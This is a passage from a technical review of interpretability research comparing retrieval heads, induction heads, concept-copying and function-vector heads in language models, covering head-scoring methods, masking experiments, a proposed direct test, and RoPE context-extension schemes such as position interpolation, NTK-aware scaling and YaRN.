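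Other researchers select heads on one set of examples and test them on another. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) describes doing this by masking the selected heads and comparing the damage with matched controls. *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads* (2026) also uses matched controls. For every retrieval head it masks, it masks a random head from the same layer in a control run. Lin and colleagues could have recorded which heads copy the fifth token of one UUID and masked them at the fifth token of another. That would have shown whether the changing selection follows a pattern or only reflects where attention happened to fall.

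They also tested whether fixed heads can take over from active ones. On inputs of 5,000 tokens, they masked more and more of the active heads and counted how many others began to copy. Once they had masked five or more, between 4.5 and 7 of the newly active heads came from the fixed top 20. Accuracy still fell from 1.0 to 0 once they had masked 20 heads. They conclude that fixed heads cannot replace the active ones. But the masked heads must have included many of the fixed top 20, which left few to take over.

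Another experiment is a fairer comparison, because it uses five heads in each condition and does not choose them by whether they attend to the answer token. Lin and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict each head's activity from the model's final vector, and used it to pick five heads whenever the model needed to look something up. The model could then read only the passages that these heads attended to. The questions came from HotpotQA, a benchmark that requires combining facts from several passages.

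Llama-3.1-8B reached an F1 score of 0.559 with the predicted heads, 0.510 with five fixed ones and 0.376 with five random ones. Llama-3.2-3B did better with fixed heads, 0.539 against 0.499. In the other three models, the predicted heads led by less than 0.02. The advantage also depends on the number of heads. With ten, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.388 with predicted heads, 0.377 with fixed ones and 0.381 with random ones that changed at each lookup. Choosing heads by context may help a little, but these results support the view much less strongly than the masking experiment seems to.

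Lin and colleagues also report that the model's final vector correlates strongly (0.915) with the heads that copy two tokens later, and suggest that the model plans its retrieval. Every UUID has the same format, so the correlation may partly reflect how much of the string the model has already written.

### Two routes for copying a word

A random identifier can only be copied literally, but most text also has a meaning, which can span several tokens. A model may read the word "waxwing", for example, as "w", "ax" and "wing". Feucht and colleagues distinguish token-level induction heads from concept induction heads, which suggests one way the heads in the pool might differ. They looked for both kinds in Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B by patching, or inserting a head's output from one run of the model into another.

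1. Write a string of random tokens followed by "waxwing". After a line break, repeat the random tokens and add only "w". The model can now continue with "ax" by copying.
2. Make a corrupted version in which different random tokens replace everything before the line break, so that there is nothing to copy.
3. Run the model on the intact version and record one head's output at the last random token, just before the second "w".
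4. Insert this output at the same place in the corrupted run, and measure how much it raises the probability of "ax" after "w".

The head acts one position before "w", so if it raises the probability of "ax", it has passed on more than the next token. Write $P(c_2)$ for the probability of the word's second token in the corrupted run and $P_h(c_2)$ for its probability with head $h$ patched. The concept-copying score is the average increase over a set $C$ of 1,024 names and phrases:

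$$\text{concept score}(h) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\big[P_h(c_2) - P(c_2)\big]$$

The token-copying score uses random tokens in place of the word and measures the increase for the next token. As a check, Feucht and colleagues also measured the increase for the second token of a random string. The largest effects were at most a third as large as those for real words, so concept heads do not simply copy any two tokens at once.

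Few heads score high on both measures. The two scores are uncorrelated in Llama-3-8B and negatively correlated in the other three models. Token heads and concept heads also attend to different tokens, though a few heads do some of both. When Llama-2-7B is about to repeat "windowpane", which its tokenizer splits into "window", "p" and "ane", token heads attend to "window". Concept heads attend to "ane", the last token, where models tend to represent the meaning of the whole word.

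The retrieval score gives a concept head no credit for attending to "ane" as the model writes "window", because "ane" is not the token being written. If the next word is a single token, its first token is also its last, so both kinds of head can get credit. A needle made of common English words will therefore pick out both kinds, while a needle of random characters will mainly pick out token heads.

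Feucht and colleagues masked each kind of head on numbered lists of ten words. A second list began below the first, and the model had to supply its tenth entry, for example the English translation of the tenth French word. These are the results for Llama-2-7B:

| Task | Token heads masked | Concept heads masked |
|---|---|---|
| Copying nonsense tokens | Fails | Hardly affected |
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Hardly affected | Large drop |
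| Copying English words | Hardly affected | Hardly affected |
| Capitalizing English words | Hardly affected | Hardly affected |

The separation is less clean in other models. In OLMo-2-7B, masking concept heads also damaged nonsense copying, and in Pythia-6.9B, masking token heads also damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms. Feucht and colleagues have no good explanation for the Pythia result, but they note that Pythia trained on about 0.3 trillion tokens, while the other models trained on at least 2 trillion. Pythia's two kinds of head may therefore not have fully separated. The effect was also weaker in Llama-2-7B for single-token words.

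Masking only 32 token heads, about 3% of all heads, was enough to cause paraphrasing. Llama-2-7B, prompted to repeat a literary sentence exactly, changed "in many cases" to "many times" and left out the phrase "not without pleasure". Llama-3-8B turned a four-line Python loop into an equivalent single line. Feucht and colleagues chose 32 because masking that many showed the effect without stopping the copying altogether, so these examples illustrate the paraphrasing but don't show how often it happens.

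In a needle test, a model could therefore recite "eat a sandwich in Dolores Park" by either route. With its token heads masked, it might recommend having a sandwich in Dolores Park when the sun is out. A test that scores the main content would count most of that as correct, so it can miss the loss of one route entirely. By contrast, a model can copy a UUID only by the token route. Masking 20 retrieval heads in Llama-2-7B-80K lowered its score on English needles by 31 points, so either those heads included both kinds, or one route alone is not enough at long range. The dual-route experiments used only short lists and random strings, so their results don't show which explanation is right.

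Oskin considers his results consistent with two routes, since questions that repeat a word from the passage work at a great distance and questions that only describe it do not. But he varied how the question identified the passage, whereas Feucht and colleagues varied what the model had to write. In their patching prompts, a concept head can find "waxwing" only because the random tokens before it repeat, and in their lists, the number "10." marks the right word. A head can therefore find a word by a literal match and then copy its meaning, so the discovery of concept heads doesn't show that retrieval heads search by meaning.

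The two routes can give different answers when a model has to choose a pronoun. According to *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026), token-level copying repeats the most recent pronoun, while concept-level copying retrieves the pronoun that belongs to a particular person, identified in the text by occupation. Masking a small set of concept-copying heads caused large, consistent drops in accuracy. A needle test with a similar conflict would show which route a model used, unlike an ordinary needle test.

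### Heads that carry the task

Some heads matter for copying because they represent what to do with a word, without supplying the word. If a prompt lists words with their opposites, certain heads output a representation of the task "give the opposite". Researchers call this representation a function vector, because adding it while the model processes a different prompt can make the model perform the same task. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares these function-vector heads with induction heads in twelve models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, ranging from 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

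They first averaged each head's output over many prompts for a task. Then they shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the examples no longer showed the task, and replaced the head's output with its average. The function-vector score is the resulting gain in the probability of the correct answer $y$:

$$\text{function-vector score}(h) = P(y \mid \text{shuffled examples},\ h \text{ replaced}) - P(y \mid \text{shuffled examples})$$

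The top 2% of heads by function-vector score and the top 2% by induction score did not overlap in seven models, and overlapped by 5 to 15% in the other five. The smallest model has only 48 heads, so its top 2% is a single head and the lack of overlap there means little. The two scores are still related. In most of the models, function-vector heads ranked at around the 90th to 95th percentile of induction scores, and induction heads ranked about as high on the function-vector score.

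This correlation can make the results of masking experiments misleading. When Yin and Steinhardt masked the heads with the highest induction scores, the models became worse at learning tasks from examples. But when they left the top 2% of function-vector heads unmasked, masking induction heads did about as little harm as masking random heads in models with more than a billion parameters. Masking function-vector heads while leaving the top induction heads unmasked still did serious harm. Most of the apparent contribution of induction heads therefore came from heads that scored high on both measures.

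The same problem could affect retrieval heads. A needle prompt has no worked examples, but the model must still represent what the question requires. If some of the masked retrieval heads also represent the task, masking them could make the model fail by disrupting that representation, even though it could still copy the needle. Wu and colleagues did not exclude such heads from their masking, and Yin and Steinhardt's tasks did not include a needle test, so the size of this effect is unknown.

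Feucht and colleagues show that copying a word's meaning and setting the output language can be separated in translation. They took the outputs of concept heads from a prompt translating "child" from Spanish to Italian and inserted them into a prompt translating another word from Japanese to Chinese. Llama-2-7B then wrote the Chinese word for "child". In a similar experiment, they inserted the outputs of function-vector heads from a French–English prompt into a German–Russian one, which changed the language of the answer to English but kept its meaning. The separation is incomplete because, in both Llama models, the head with the highest concept-copying score also has the highest function-vector score. Masking that head would therefore affect both jobs.

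Heads can also change function during training. In seven Pythia models, Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many strong function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. No head changed in the other direction. Some concept heads in OLMo-2-7B also copied single tokens first, though Feucht and colleagues found this pattern less clear in Pythia.

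Yin and Steinhardt offer two explanations and point out a problem with each. The first is that induction may be a stepping stone to the more complex function-vector mechanism, but this does not account for function-vector heads that never had high induction scores. The second is that function-vector heads may combine induction with something else, so their induction scores fall as their attention becomes more varied. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that masking function-vector heads with low induction scores still hurts learning from examples.

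Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested the stepping-stone idea directly. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model but removed the training signal at every token that induction could have predicted, which was 31.7% of tokens. By the end of training, the model's accuracy at repeating random tokens was 66% lower than a normally trained model's. Only one of its 128 heads ever exceeded an induction score of 0.8, compared with 12 in the normal model. Removing the signal from an equal number of random tokens had almost no effect on copying over the first 5,000 steps, so the drop in copying was not simply due to less training.

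Function-vector and concept heads still developed. On 34 tasks where the model had to produce an answer that did not appear in the examples, the altered model averaged 22.1% and the normal one 15.1%. Strong induction heads therefore don't seem necessary for these other heads to form. The evidence is limited because some weak induction attention survived and the main results come from one training run of each model.

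A head's induction score can also fall without the head taking up another job. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) followed three models with about a billion parameters and found that which heads performed induction changed substantially over training. In OLMoE, the two heads most selective for the induction target early in training had almost completely lost that preference by the end. A list of induction or retrieval heads describes one checkpoint, and a later checkpoint may use different heads for the same behaviour.

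### Heads shared between tasks

In *Different Heads, Same Fragile Tasks*, Anand, Ilanyan and colleagues found that masking the heads identified on one task lowered accuracy broadly across other tasks within each model they tested, which would not happen if every task had its own copying heads. They built eight fact-extraction tasks from 10-K filings, the annual reports that American companies submit to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and ran them on three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each task, they ranked heads by how well their attention picked out the text relevant to the question. They then masked the top heads from one task and measured accuracy on all eight.

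This supports a shared pool, at least for extracting facts from similar documents. However, a similar result could arise if some tasks collapse whichever heads are removed. The tasks that collapsed were partly the same across models, with the results in one model accounting for 18 to 59% of the variation in another. To check whether the masked heads carried the answer, Anand and colleagues restored the heads' original outputs. This recovered much or nearly all of the lost log-probability of the answer, while restoring random heads, low-ranked heads or other heads from the same layers did not. The masked heads therefore seem to carry information that several tasks use.

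Models that read images show similar transfer between tasks that are less alike. *From Retrieval to Recognition* (2026) identified heads that Qwen2-VL-2B uses to read text, tables and formulas in pictures. Masking the top 20 heads for each type of reading lowered recall on a separate retrieval test from 0.91 to 0.36 for text heads, 0.40 for table heads and 0.25 for formula heads. In the newer Qwen3-VL, the effect across tasks depended more on how many heads were masked.

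*Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads* (2024) compared the retrieval scores of all heads between tasks. The scores were much less similar between question answering and finding citations in a summary task than between different question-answering tasks. This suggests that sharing is limited and that each task uses its own subset of heads.

Patel, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) provide clearer evidence of such subsets in *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models*. They repeated the needle test in English, German, Chinese, Swahili and Afrikaans and counted every head with a retrieval score of at least 0.01, a much lower threshold than the original 0.1. In Llama-3.1-8B, 183 heads qualified, 46% of them in all five languages and 12% in only one.

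They then wrote the needle in one language and had the model answer in another. A head scored when it attended most to the needle token whose translation the model was writing. In Qwen2.5-7B, only two of the top 15 heads on this test were among the top 15 ordinary retrieval heads for English. The overlap was 26 of the top 50 and 63 of the top 100. Random rankings of the model's 784 heads would share about 3 of the top 50 and 13 of the top 100. The two tests therefore find largely the same heads but rank them differently, and most of the strongest heads for copying a word are not among the strongest for translating it.

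Cross-language heads were often more important for reasoning than ordinary retrieval heads, even when the question and answer were in the same language. On a multiple-choice benchmark in five languages, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 29.3% with no heads masked and 25.5% with 25 random heads masked. Masking the top 25 ordinary retrieval heads lowered the average to 12.1%, and masking the top 25 cross-language heads lowered it to 8.6%. In Chinese, however, masking the ordinary retrieval heads lowered the score more.

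When the needle is in English and the answer must be in German, the model also can't copy most words token by token, because the tokens it has to write are not in the input. The UUID test instead prevents copying by concept. Patel and colleagues found most of the leading cross-language heads in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-7B, while 18 of the top 50 ordinary retrieval heads were in the last three layers. Feucht and colleagues found a similar pattern in their models, with concept heads mostly in early-to-middle layers and token heads more often in late ones. Both kinds of head can copy an ordinary English needle, so a test that uses one ranks them together.

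## Do tests for induction and for retrieval pick out the same heads?

Scoring every head in a single model for both induction and retrieval would help considerably in deciding between the three views, because it would show whether the same heads score highest on both. No published study seems to have done this. RazorAttention's results suggest that a long enough list of induction heads includes most of the retrieval heads, but not that the two lists match.

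Separate papers report induction and retrieval scores for Llama-3-8B. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* maps the prefix-matching scores of all 1,024 heads. About 31 of them (3%) score 0.3 or more, and some reach 0.98. *DeCoRe* (2024), which describes a way to reduce hallucination using retrieval heads, gives retrieval scores for selected heads of the same model. These scores fall below 0.1 just before the 50th head. Two unrelated lists of 31 and 49 heads would have one or two heads in common, while lists from tests that picked out the same heads would share nearly all 31. Neither paper reports how many heads the two lists share.

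### Symbolic induction heads

The closest published comparison is *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, by Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025). They gave Llama-3-70B two examples of a pattern and the start of a third. The last token repeated the first in ABA patterns and the second in ABB patterns. The model couldn't rely on familiar phrases because the tokens were random, but it completed 95% of the patterns correctly.

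Yang and colleagues describe three stages:

1. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads mark each token with its role in the pattern, A or B.
2. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads predict the role of the next token from the earlier examples.
3. In later layers, heads that they call retrieval heads look up which token has that role in the unfinished example.

They identified the heads by patching each head's output from one prompt into another. For symbolic induction heads, both prompts had the same correct token, but in different roles. If a head carries the role, patching its output should make the model answer with the wrong token. For retrieval heads, they kept the pattern the same and swapped the two tokens of the last example.

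Across all heads, Yang and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.13 between the symbolic induction score and the ordinary prefix-matching score, and they conclude that different heads perform symbolic and ordinary induction. They also found almost no relation between the scores for symbolic induction and retrieval. But they did not compare retrieval with ordinary induction, which is the comparison this section is about.

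A low correlation across all heads can also hide a good deal of overlap at the top. Suppose two lists each contain a share $p$ of a model's heads, and a fraction $f$ of each list is also on the other. The correlation between being on one list and being on the other is

$$r = \frac{f-p}{1-p}.$$

If each list contains 1% of the heads, a correlation of 0.13 means that they share about 14% of their members, fourteen times as many as expected by chance. Real scores are not all-or-nothing, so this is only an illustration. Conversely, two scores can be related even when their top heads hardly overlap, as Yin and Steinhardt found for induction heads and function-vector heads.

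The attention patterns of the third-stage heads are more relevant to the dispute. These heads attend to the token the model is about to write, as the retrieval score requires. At that point the last token is a separator. In an ABB pattern, the correct token is one of several that follow earlier separators, so a simple induction head could find it. In an ABA pattern, the correct token starts a line, so matching the separator would not lead to it. The heads attended to the correct token in both cases. Some copying heads can therefore choose a token by its role, at least in a prompt of a few dozen tokens. Yang and colleagues did not run a needle test, so these may not be the heads that retrieve needles.

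### What the other detectors reward

Several other methods identify "retrieval heads" without using Wu and colleagues' score. None of them tests for induction, but their results show how much the list of heads depends on the method.

Xiao, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *DuoAttention*, define a retrieval head by what happens when it can no longer read the distant past. They give each head a gate $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 that mixes its normal output with its output when it can read only the attention sinks and recent tokens:

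$$\text{output} = \alpha \cdot \text{full attention} + (1-\alpha)\cdot \text{sinks and recent tokens}.$$

All gates start at 1. The model then has to recite ten random 32-word passkeys hidden in a long text. Training changes only the gates. It penalises any change in the model's final vectors while it recites the passkeys, and adds a smaller penalty for every gate that stays open:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{change}} + 0.05 \sum_h |\alpha_h| .$$

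A head's gate stays high only if losing access to the distant text changes what the model computes. The test therefore counts helper heads that never attend to the answer token, including echo heads. The passkeys are random words that the model must repeat exactly, so a literal induction head should also keep a high gate.

Xiao and colleagues report that choosing heads with trained gates preserves passkey retrieval better than choosing them by attention patterns, the approach they attribute to RazorAttention. But they ran both methods on the passkey data, so they didn't test RazorAttention's own probe, which uses repeated random tokens.

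To keep needle performance close to the original, they gave full attention to the heads on their lists, which made up 25% of the heads in Llama-2-7B and 50% in a long-context Llama-3-8B. The share is higher in Llama-3-8B partly because four query heads share each set of keys and values, and a single gate controls all four. This grouping explains only some of the 50%, because the 51 retrieval heads that Cengizhan Bayram found in Llama-3.1-8B, in *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, are spread over 35 of the 256 groups, or 14%. Many more heads seem to use distant text than attend to the needle, although some of the 50% may be unnecessary.

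Wuwei Zhang and colleagues, in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, measure attention while the model reads the question, before it has written any of the answer. If $q$ is the set of question tokens and $D^*$ the set of tokens in the passages that hold the answer, a head's score is

$$\text{QRscore}(h) = \frac{1}{|q|}\sum_{m \in q}\ \sum_{n \in D^*} a_{m,n} .$$

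The top heads are called QRHeads and were found using only 70 questions about long chat histories. A QRHead has to find the passage relevant to the question but doesn't have to copy anything from it. It could find the passage by its meaning or by the words it shares with the question.

When Zhang and colleagues masked the top 32 QRHeads in Llama-3.1-8B, the model failed almost completely on the needle test. Masking the top 32 heads by retrieval score did much less damage, even though that score is computed on the needle test. One possible reason is that many heads can copy a passage once the model has found it, but fewer can find it.

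Strong attention to the right passage is not enough to identify it if the head attends just as strongly to a wrong one. Tran, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking*, therefore score the contrast between passages. If $s_h(d)$ is the attention that the question tokens give passage $d$ through head $h$, and $d^+$ is the right passage, the score is

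$$\text{CoRe}(h) = \frac{e^{s_h(d^+)/t}}{\sum_{d} e^{s_h(d)/t}} ,$$

where the constant $t$ sets how sharply the score separates the passages. They averaged it over 1,000 search questions, each with one right passage and 49 similar but wrong ones, and kept the top 8 heads, which they call CoRe heads. Attention from these heads ranked passages better than attention from QRHeads or needle-test heads. With Llama-3.1-8B, the average ranking scores on a collection of search tasks were 52.1, 51.3 and 50.0.

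Bayram uses a faster version of the needle test. His detector looks only at the position where the answer begins and counts how often a head's strongest attention falls anywhere in the needle. A head can pass by attending to the words "secret passphrase" without attending to the passphrase itself. To check this detector, he fed the model the correct answer and measured attention from the answer's tokens back to the needle. A head scores well on the fast detector mainly by finding the needle, and on the check by following the needle token by token, which a literal induction head would do well.

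Masking all 87 heads that the fast detector found in OLMo-2-7B lowered accuracy from 100% to zero, while masking 87 random heads had no effect. In Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy was still 58% with all 58 detected heads masked, so the detector must have missed some heads that can perform the task.

### How far the lists agree

If two lists of $k$ heads were unrelated, they would have $k^2/N$ heads in common on average in a model with $N$ heads. For two lists of 8 in a model with 1,024 heads, this is

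$$\frac{8 \times 8}{1024} = 0.0625 .$$

They would have at least one head in common about 6% of the time, and three or more about once in 58,000 times. The table compares the overlaps between the published lists with those expected by chance. Most of the figures come from Tran and colleagues, but the overlaps of 8 and 32 between needle-test heads and QRHeads come from Zhang and colleagues.

| Lists compared | Model | Top 8 | Top 32 | Top 64 |
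|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated lists | Any with 1,024 heads | 0.06 | 1 | 4 |
| Needle test and CoRe | Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 16 | 30 |
| Needle test and CoRe | Mistral-7B | 2 | 19 | 35 |
| QRHead and CoRe | Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | 27 | 53 |
| QRHead and CoRe | Mistral-7B | 2 | 25 | 48 |
| Needle test and QRHead | Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 8 | 32 |
| Needle test and QRHead | Mistral-7B | 1 | not reported | not reported |

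The needle test and the CoRe detector differ more in how they rank heads than in which heads they find. In the second row, their top-8 lists share no heads, but their top-32 lists share half, compared with the 3% expected by chance. If each top 8 were drawn at random from its list of 32, the two would share no heads about a third of the time, so the zero is weak evidence that needle-test heads and CoRe heads are different kinds.

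The CoRe ranking is quite stable. When Tran and colleagues repeated the selection with different questions, two lists of 8 heads had 7.3 in common on average. Lists based on medical, financial or fact-checking questions all had at least 6 in common. A different sample of questions would therefore be unlikely to remove the difference in order between the needle-test heads and the CoRe heads.

In Llama-3.1-8B, Tran and colleagues found that 27 of the top 32 CoRe heads are also QRHeads and 16 are also needle-test heads, so at least 11 heads must be on all three lists. Zhang and colleagues found only 8 heads that were both needle-test heads and QRHeads, so the lists must differ between the two studies. Tran and colleagues looked for QRHeads with search questions instead of chat histories, which probably changed the QRHead list.

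The detectors also pick out heads at different depths. The top 8 CoRe heads in Llama-3.1-8B are in layers 8 to 14, while the top 8 needle-test heads range from layer 5 to layer 27. When Tran and colleagues removed the last half of the layers, CoRe heads still ranked passages almost as well. The model seems to have identified the right passage by the middle layers, and later heads can then copy from it.

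Head 0 of layer 18 is the only head on all three top-8 lists for Mistral, and it is also the first needle-test head listed. In Oskin's measurements, this head behaves much like an induction head. The first CoRe head listed, head 21 of layer 15, behaves more like an echo head in his data. An echo head could help find a passage by attending to words that the question repeats. These matches assume that the two studies number the heads the same way and used versions of Mistral with a common base. Two heads are too few to settle the question, but they show that a leading retrieval head can also be a strong induction head.

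Bayram's two detectors disagree even though both use the same needles. He reports that their lists of heads have a Jaccard similarity of 22% in Qwen2.5-7B and 47% in OLMo-2-7B. For lists of equal length, a similarity of $J$ means that each list shares a fraction $2J/(1+J)$ of its heads with the other, or 36% in Qwen and 64% in OLMo-2. Chance would give about 7% and 8.5%. In a later run, the similarity in Qwen was only 14%. If two needle detectors can disagree this much, a moderate difference between an induction list and a retrieval list would not show that they contain different kinds of heads.

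One study that does include an induction test, *BOSCH* (Ghaddar, Kobyzev and colleagues, 2026), compared ways of choosing which heads in Qwen3 models can be limited to the last 1,024 tokens. Two of the methods used needle tests and ranked heads by how far back they attended. The induction test, RazorAttention's probe, picked quite different heads from those two methods, but similar heads to a pruning method that estimates each head's effect on the model's loss.

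When Ghaddar and colleagues restricted a quarter of the heads in Qwen3-8B, the needle score stayed above 94 with all three methods, compared with 99.1 for the original model. When they restricted three quarters, the score was 64.9 with RazorAttention's probe, and 22.6 and 13.0 with the two distance measures. The probe, which uses random tokens, was therefore a better guide to which heads are needed for the needle test than attention distance measured in needle tests themselves. This supports a link between induction and retrieval, but the comparison is weak because neither distance measure excludes the attention sink. An idle head that attends to the first token therefore looks like a long-range head on both measures, although it would not get a high retrieval score.

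Ghaddar and colleagues also searched directly for the best combination of heads to restrict, and the result beat every fixed ranking. The best combination changed with the number of heads restricted. Of the heads restricted when the limit was 25% of all heads, between 26 and 30% had full attention again when it was 50%. This fits the view that heads share the work of copying, because a head that is dispensable when few others are restricted may become necessary when many are.

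### When the heads form

It would be hard to regard induction heads and retrieval heads as the same heads if they appeared at very different times in training. Yin and Steinhardt saw induction heads appear in Pythia models at around step 1,000 (about 2 billion tokens). Bayram counted the heads that passed his fast detector's threshold of 0.1 at each of 45 OLMo-2-7B checkpoints between 84 billion and 3,859 billion tokens. The count stayed near 100 until about 2,014 billion tokens, then rose about 3.5-fold to between 300 and 449.

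Bayram concludes that retrieval heads form late and abruptly, but his data only show when they became more numerous. The data can't show when the heads first appeared, because the first checkpoint already had about 100 of them, more than the 87 in the finished model. By then OLMo-2 had trained on about 40 times as many tokens as the Pythia models needed to develop induction heads. The first 100 retrieval heads could therefore have appeared together with OLMo-2's induction heads or long after them.

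The later rise could also be smaller than it looks. A head counts as a retrieval head as soon as its score passes 0.1, so if 200 heads moved from 0.09 to 0.11, the count would triple with little change in the model. At one checkpoint during the plateau, the count fell to 112 and then recovered, which suggests many heads were close to the threshold. Bayram varied the threshold in other analyses but does not report the count over training at other thresholds. Plotting the sum of all retrieval scores, or the scores of the top 20 heads, would show whether retrieval itself had become stronger.

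The finished model's 87 heads are also hard to reconcile with a plateau of 300 or more, and Bayram does not explain the difference. The checkpoints come from the first stage of pretraining, so the final stage may have concentrated retrieval in fewer heads, or the measurements may have differed in some detail. All the checkpoints also come from one training run, and a run with different data or a different learning-rate schedule might not show the same jump.

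The heads' positions in the network don't settle the question either. Olsson and colleagues found that most induction heads were in the first half of the network in models with 24 and 40 layers. The top 8 needle-test heads in Llama-3.1-8B are centred on layer 16 of 32. Retrieval heads may be somewhat deeper on average, but the ranges overlap enough that many heads could be both.

### A direct test

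Llama-3.1-8B would be a good model for the missing comparison because it accepts inputs of more than 100,000 tokens and researchers have already published several lists of its retrieval heads.

1. Put a block of 200 random tokens into ordinary text and repeat it 1,000, 3,000, 10,000, 30,000 or 100,000 tokens later. Measure every head's induction score at each distance.
2. Put a needle into the same text at the same distances and measure every head's retrieval score. Use three kinds of needle: a random string, a sentence whose words the question repeats, and a sentence that shares no words with the question. Score the first token of the answer separately from the rest.
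3. Repeat both measurements with new tokens and needles, to see how well each list agrees with itself.
4. Divide the top heads into those on both lists, those only on the induction list and those only on the retrieval list. Mask equal numbers from each group and measure how well the model continues the random block and how well it retrieves the needle.

Matching the distances matters because existing studies use different ones. Bajaj and colleagues measured induction over 1,000 tokens, and Wu and colleagues measured retrieval over as many as 50,000. A head that worked only over short distances would pass the first test and fail the second, even if both tested the same ability. Retrieval can also be scored at short range, as in *When Long Helps Short* (2025), which describes using no more than 512 tokens of unrelated text.

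Both tests should also measure attention in the same way. A head that always attended slightly more to the attention sink than to the right token could have a high induction score, which averages attention weights, but a retrieval score of zero, because that score counts only the token with the most attention. Applying both measures to both tests would remove this difference.

Ranking heads by attention alone may still give the wrong order. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traced induction heads back to the training examples that produced them, and found that a probe of only the matching side worked less well than a probe of the whole head. Feucht and colleagues found a significant but noisy relation between attending to the right token and raising its probability. The relation seems closer for the strongest induction heads, since Olsson and colleagues found that heads with the highest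 prefix-matching scores were also the most likely to copy. The test should therefore also measure what each head writes, for example by its logit contribution.

The masking step needs careful controls. Bajaj and colleagues took their random heads from outside the 300 with the highest induction scores. This keeps induction heads out of the control group but may fill it with inactive heads. Active heads from the same layers that are on neither list would be better controls. The examples used for masking should also differ from those used to choose the heads.

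The three views imply different results:

| Measurement | Long-distance induction | Separate search by meaning | Shared pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap at the same distance | Nearly as high as between two runs of one test | Close to chance | Partial, and highest for random strings |
| Effect of distance | Both scores of a head fall together | A head can lose one score and keep the other | The leading heads change with distance and needle |
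| Masking heads only on the induction list | Little effect on either task | Random copying fails, needle retrieval survives | Random strings suffer more than sentences |
| Masking heads only on the retrieval list | Little effect on either task | Needle retrieval fails, random copying survives | Damage depends on the needle, and other heads partly compensate |

The predictions of the separate-kind view apply most clearly to needles made of ordinary sentences. A model can reproduce a random string only by copying it literally, so induction heads might do the copying once other heads have found where the string starts.

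A large overlap would not by itself prove the induction view. The context-sensitive heads that Saanum and colleagues found in Qwen2.5 pass an induction test, but where they attend also depends on context, so heads like these could top both lists. Testing the heads on the first answer token would help separate these possibilities, particularly when the question and the needle share no words. If the heads on both lists also locate that token in the needle, they can match by meaning as well as perform induction. If they attend to the needle only from the second token on, other heads must locate it first.

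## Do the same heads retrieve after the context window is lengthened?

Many models with long context windows started out with short ones. Meta pretrained Llama-2-7B on inputs of 4,096 tokens, and further training on longer texts produced the 80,000-token version in which Wu and colleagues masked retrieval heads. The extended model might retrieve with the same heads that already did this over short distances, or other heads might have learned to retrieve during the extra training. If retrieval heads are induction heads, we should expect the same heads to keep retrieving, since the induction rule doesn't depend on distance.

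### Three ways to extend RoPE

A model with rotary embeddings fails beyond its training length partly because its slow pairs of dimensions reach angles that never occurred in training. Llama-2-7B has 64 pairs per head and a base of 10,000. Its slowest pair turns by less than half a radian over the training length of 4,096 tokens, but by 7.6 radians, more than a full circle, over 65,536. Training covers every angle for the fastest 46 pairs, which complete at least one turn within 4,096 tokens, but only some of the angles for the other 18.

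The usual remedy is to slow the pairs down. Write $t$ for the new length divided by the old one. Position interpolation divides every position by $t$, which has the same effect as slowing every pair equally:

$$\theta_i' = \frac{\theta_i}{t}.$$

After interpolation, all distances up to the new length produce angles seen in training, but adjacent tokens become harder to tell apart. For a previous-token head that uses only pair 0, the cosine is 1 for the previous token and 0.54 for the tokens on either side of it. After 16-fold interpolation, the cosine would peak sixteen tokens back. Further training can move the peak back to the previous token, but the cosine on either side is then 0.998, so pair 0 alone barely distinguishes adjacent tokens. Induction heads depend on previous-token heads, so interpolation could weaken copying even over short distances.

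NTK-aware scaling avoids this by raising the base. The name comes from the neural tangent kernel, a theory of how networks learn, which suggests that they have trouble learning high-frequency features. The new base is

$$b' = b\, t^{\,d/(d-2)}, \qquad \theta_i' = b'^{-2i/d}.$$

Increasing the base leaves the speed of pair 0 unchanged and slows the last pair most. The exponent $d/(d-2)$ makes the last pair slow down by a factor of exactly $t$, as in position interpolation. For a 16-fold extension with 128-dimensional heads, the base is multiplied by $16^{128/126} \approx 16.72$, which raises it from 10,000 to about 167,000.

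YaRN treats fast and slow pairs differently. It sets a weight $\gamma_i$ to 0 for pairs slower than a chosen limit and to 1 for pairs faster than a second limit, with a linear ramp in between:

$$\theta_i' = \left(\frac{1-\gamma_i}{t} + \gamma_i\right)\theta_i .$$

YaRN therefore fully interpolates the slow pairs and leaves the fast pairs unchanged. It also divides the query-key products by a temperature $T$ before the softmax. A temperature below 1 enlarges the differences between the products, so attention becomes more concentrated.

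The table gives the number of tokens each pair needs for a full turn, before and after a 16-fold extension.

| Pair | Original | Position interpolation | NTK-aware scaling | YaRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fastest) | 6.3 | 101 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 32 | 628 | 10,053 | 2,569 | 628 to 10,053, depending on the limits |
| 63 (slowest) | 54,400 | 870,600 | 870,600 | 870,600 |

NTK-aware scaling still produces some rotation angles that did not occur in training. Pair 50 turned by at most 3.1 radians over the original 4,096 tokens, but after scaling it turns by up to 5.4 radians over 65,536 tokens. This is one reason to raise the base further than the formula requires, or to train the model on long texts.

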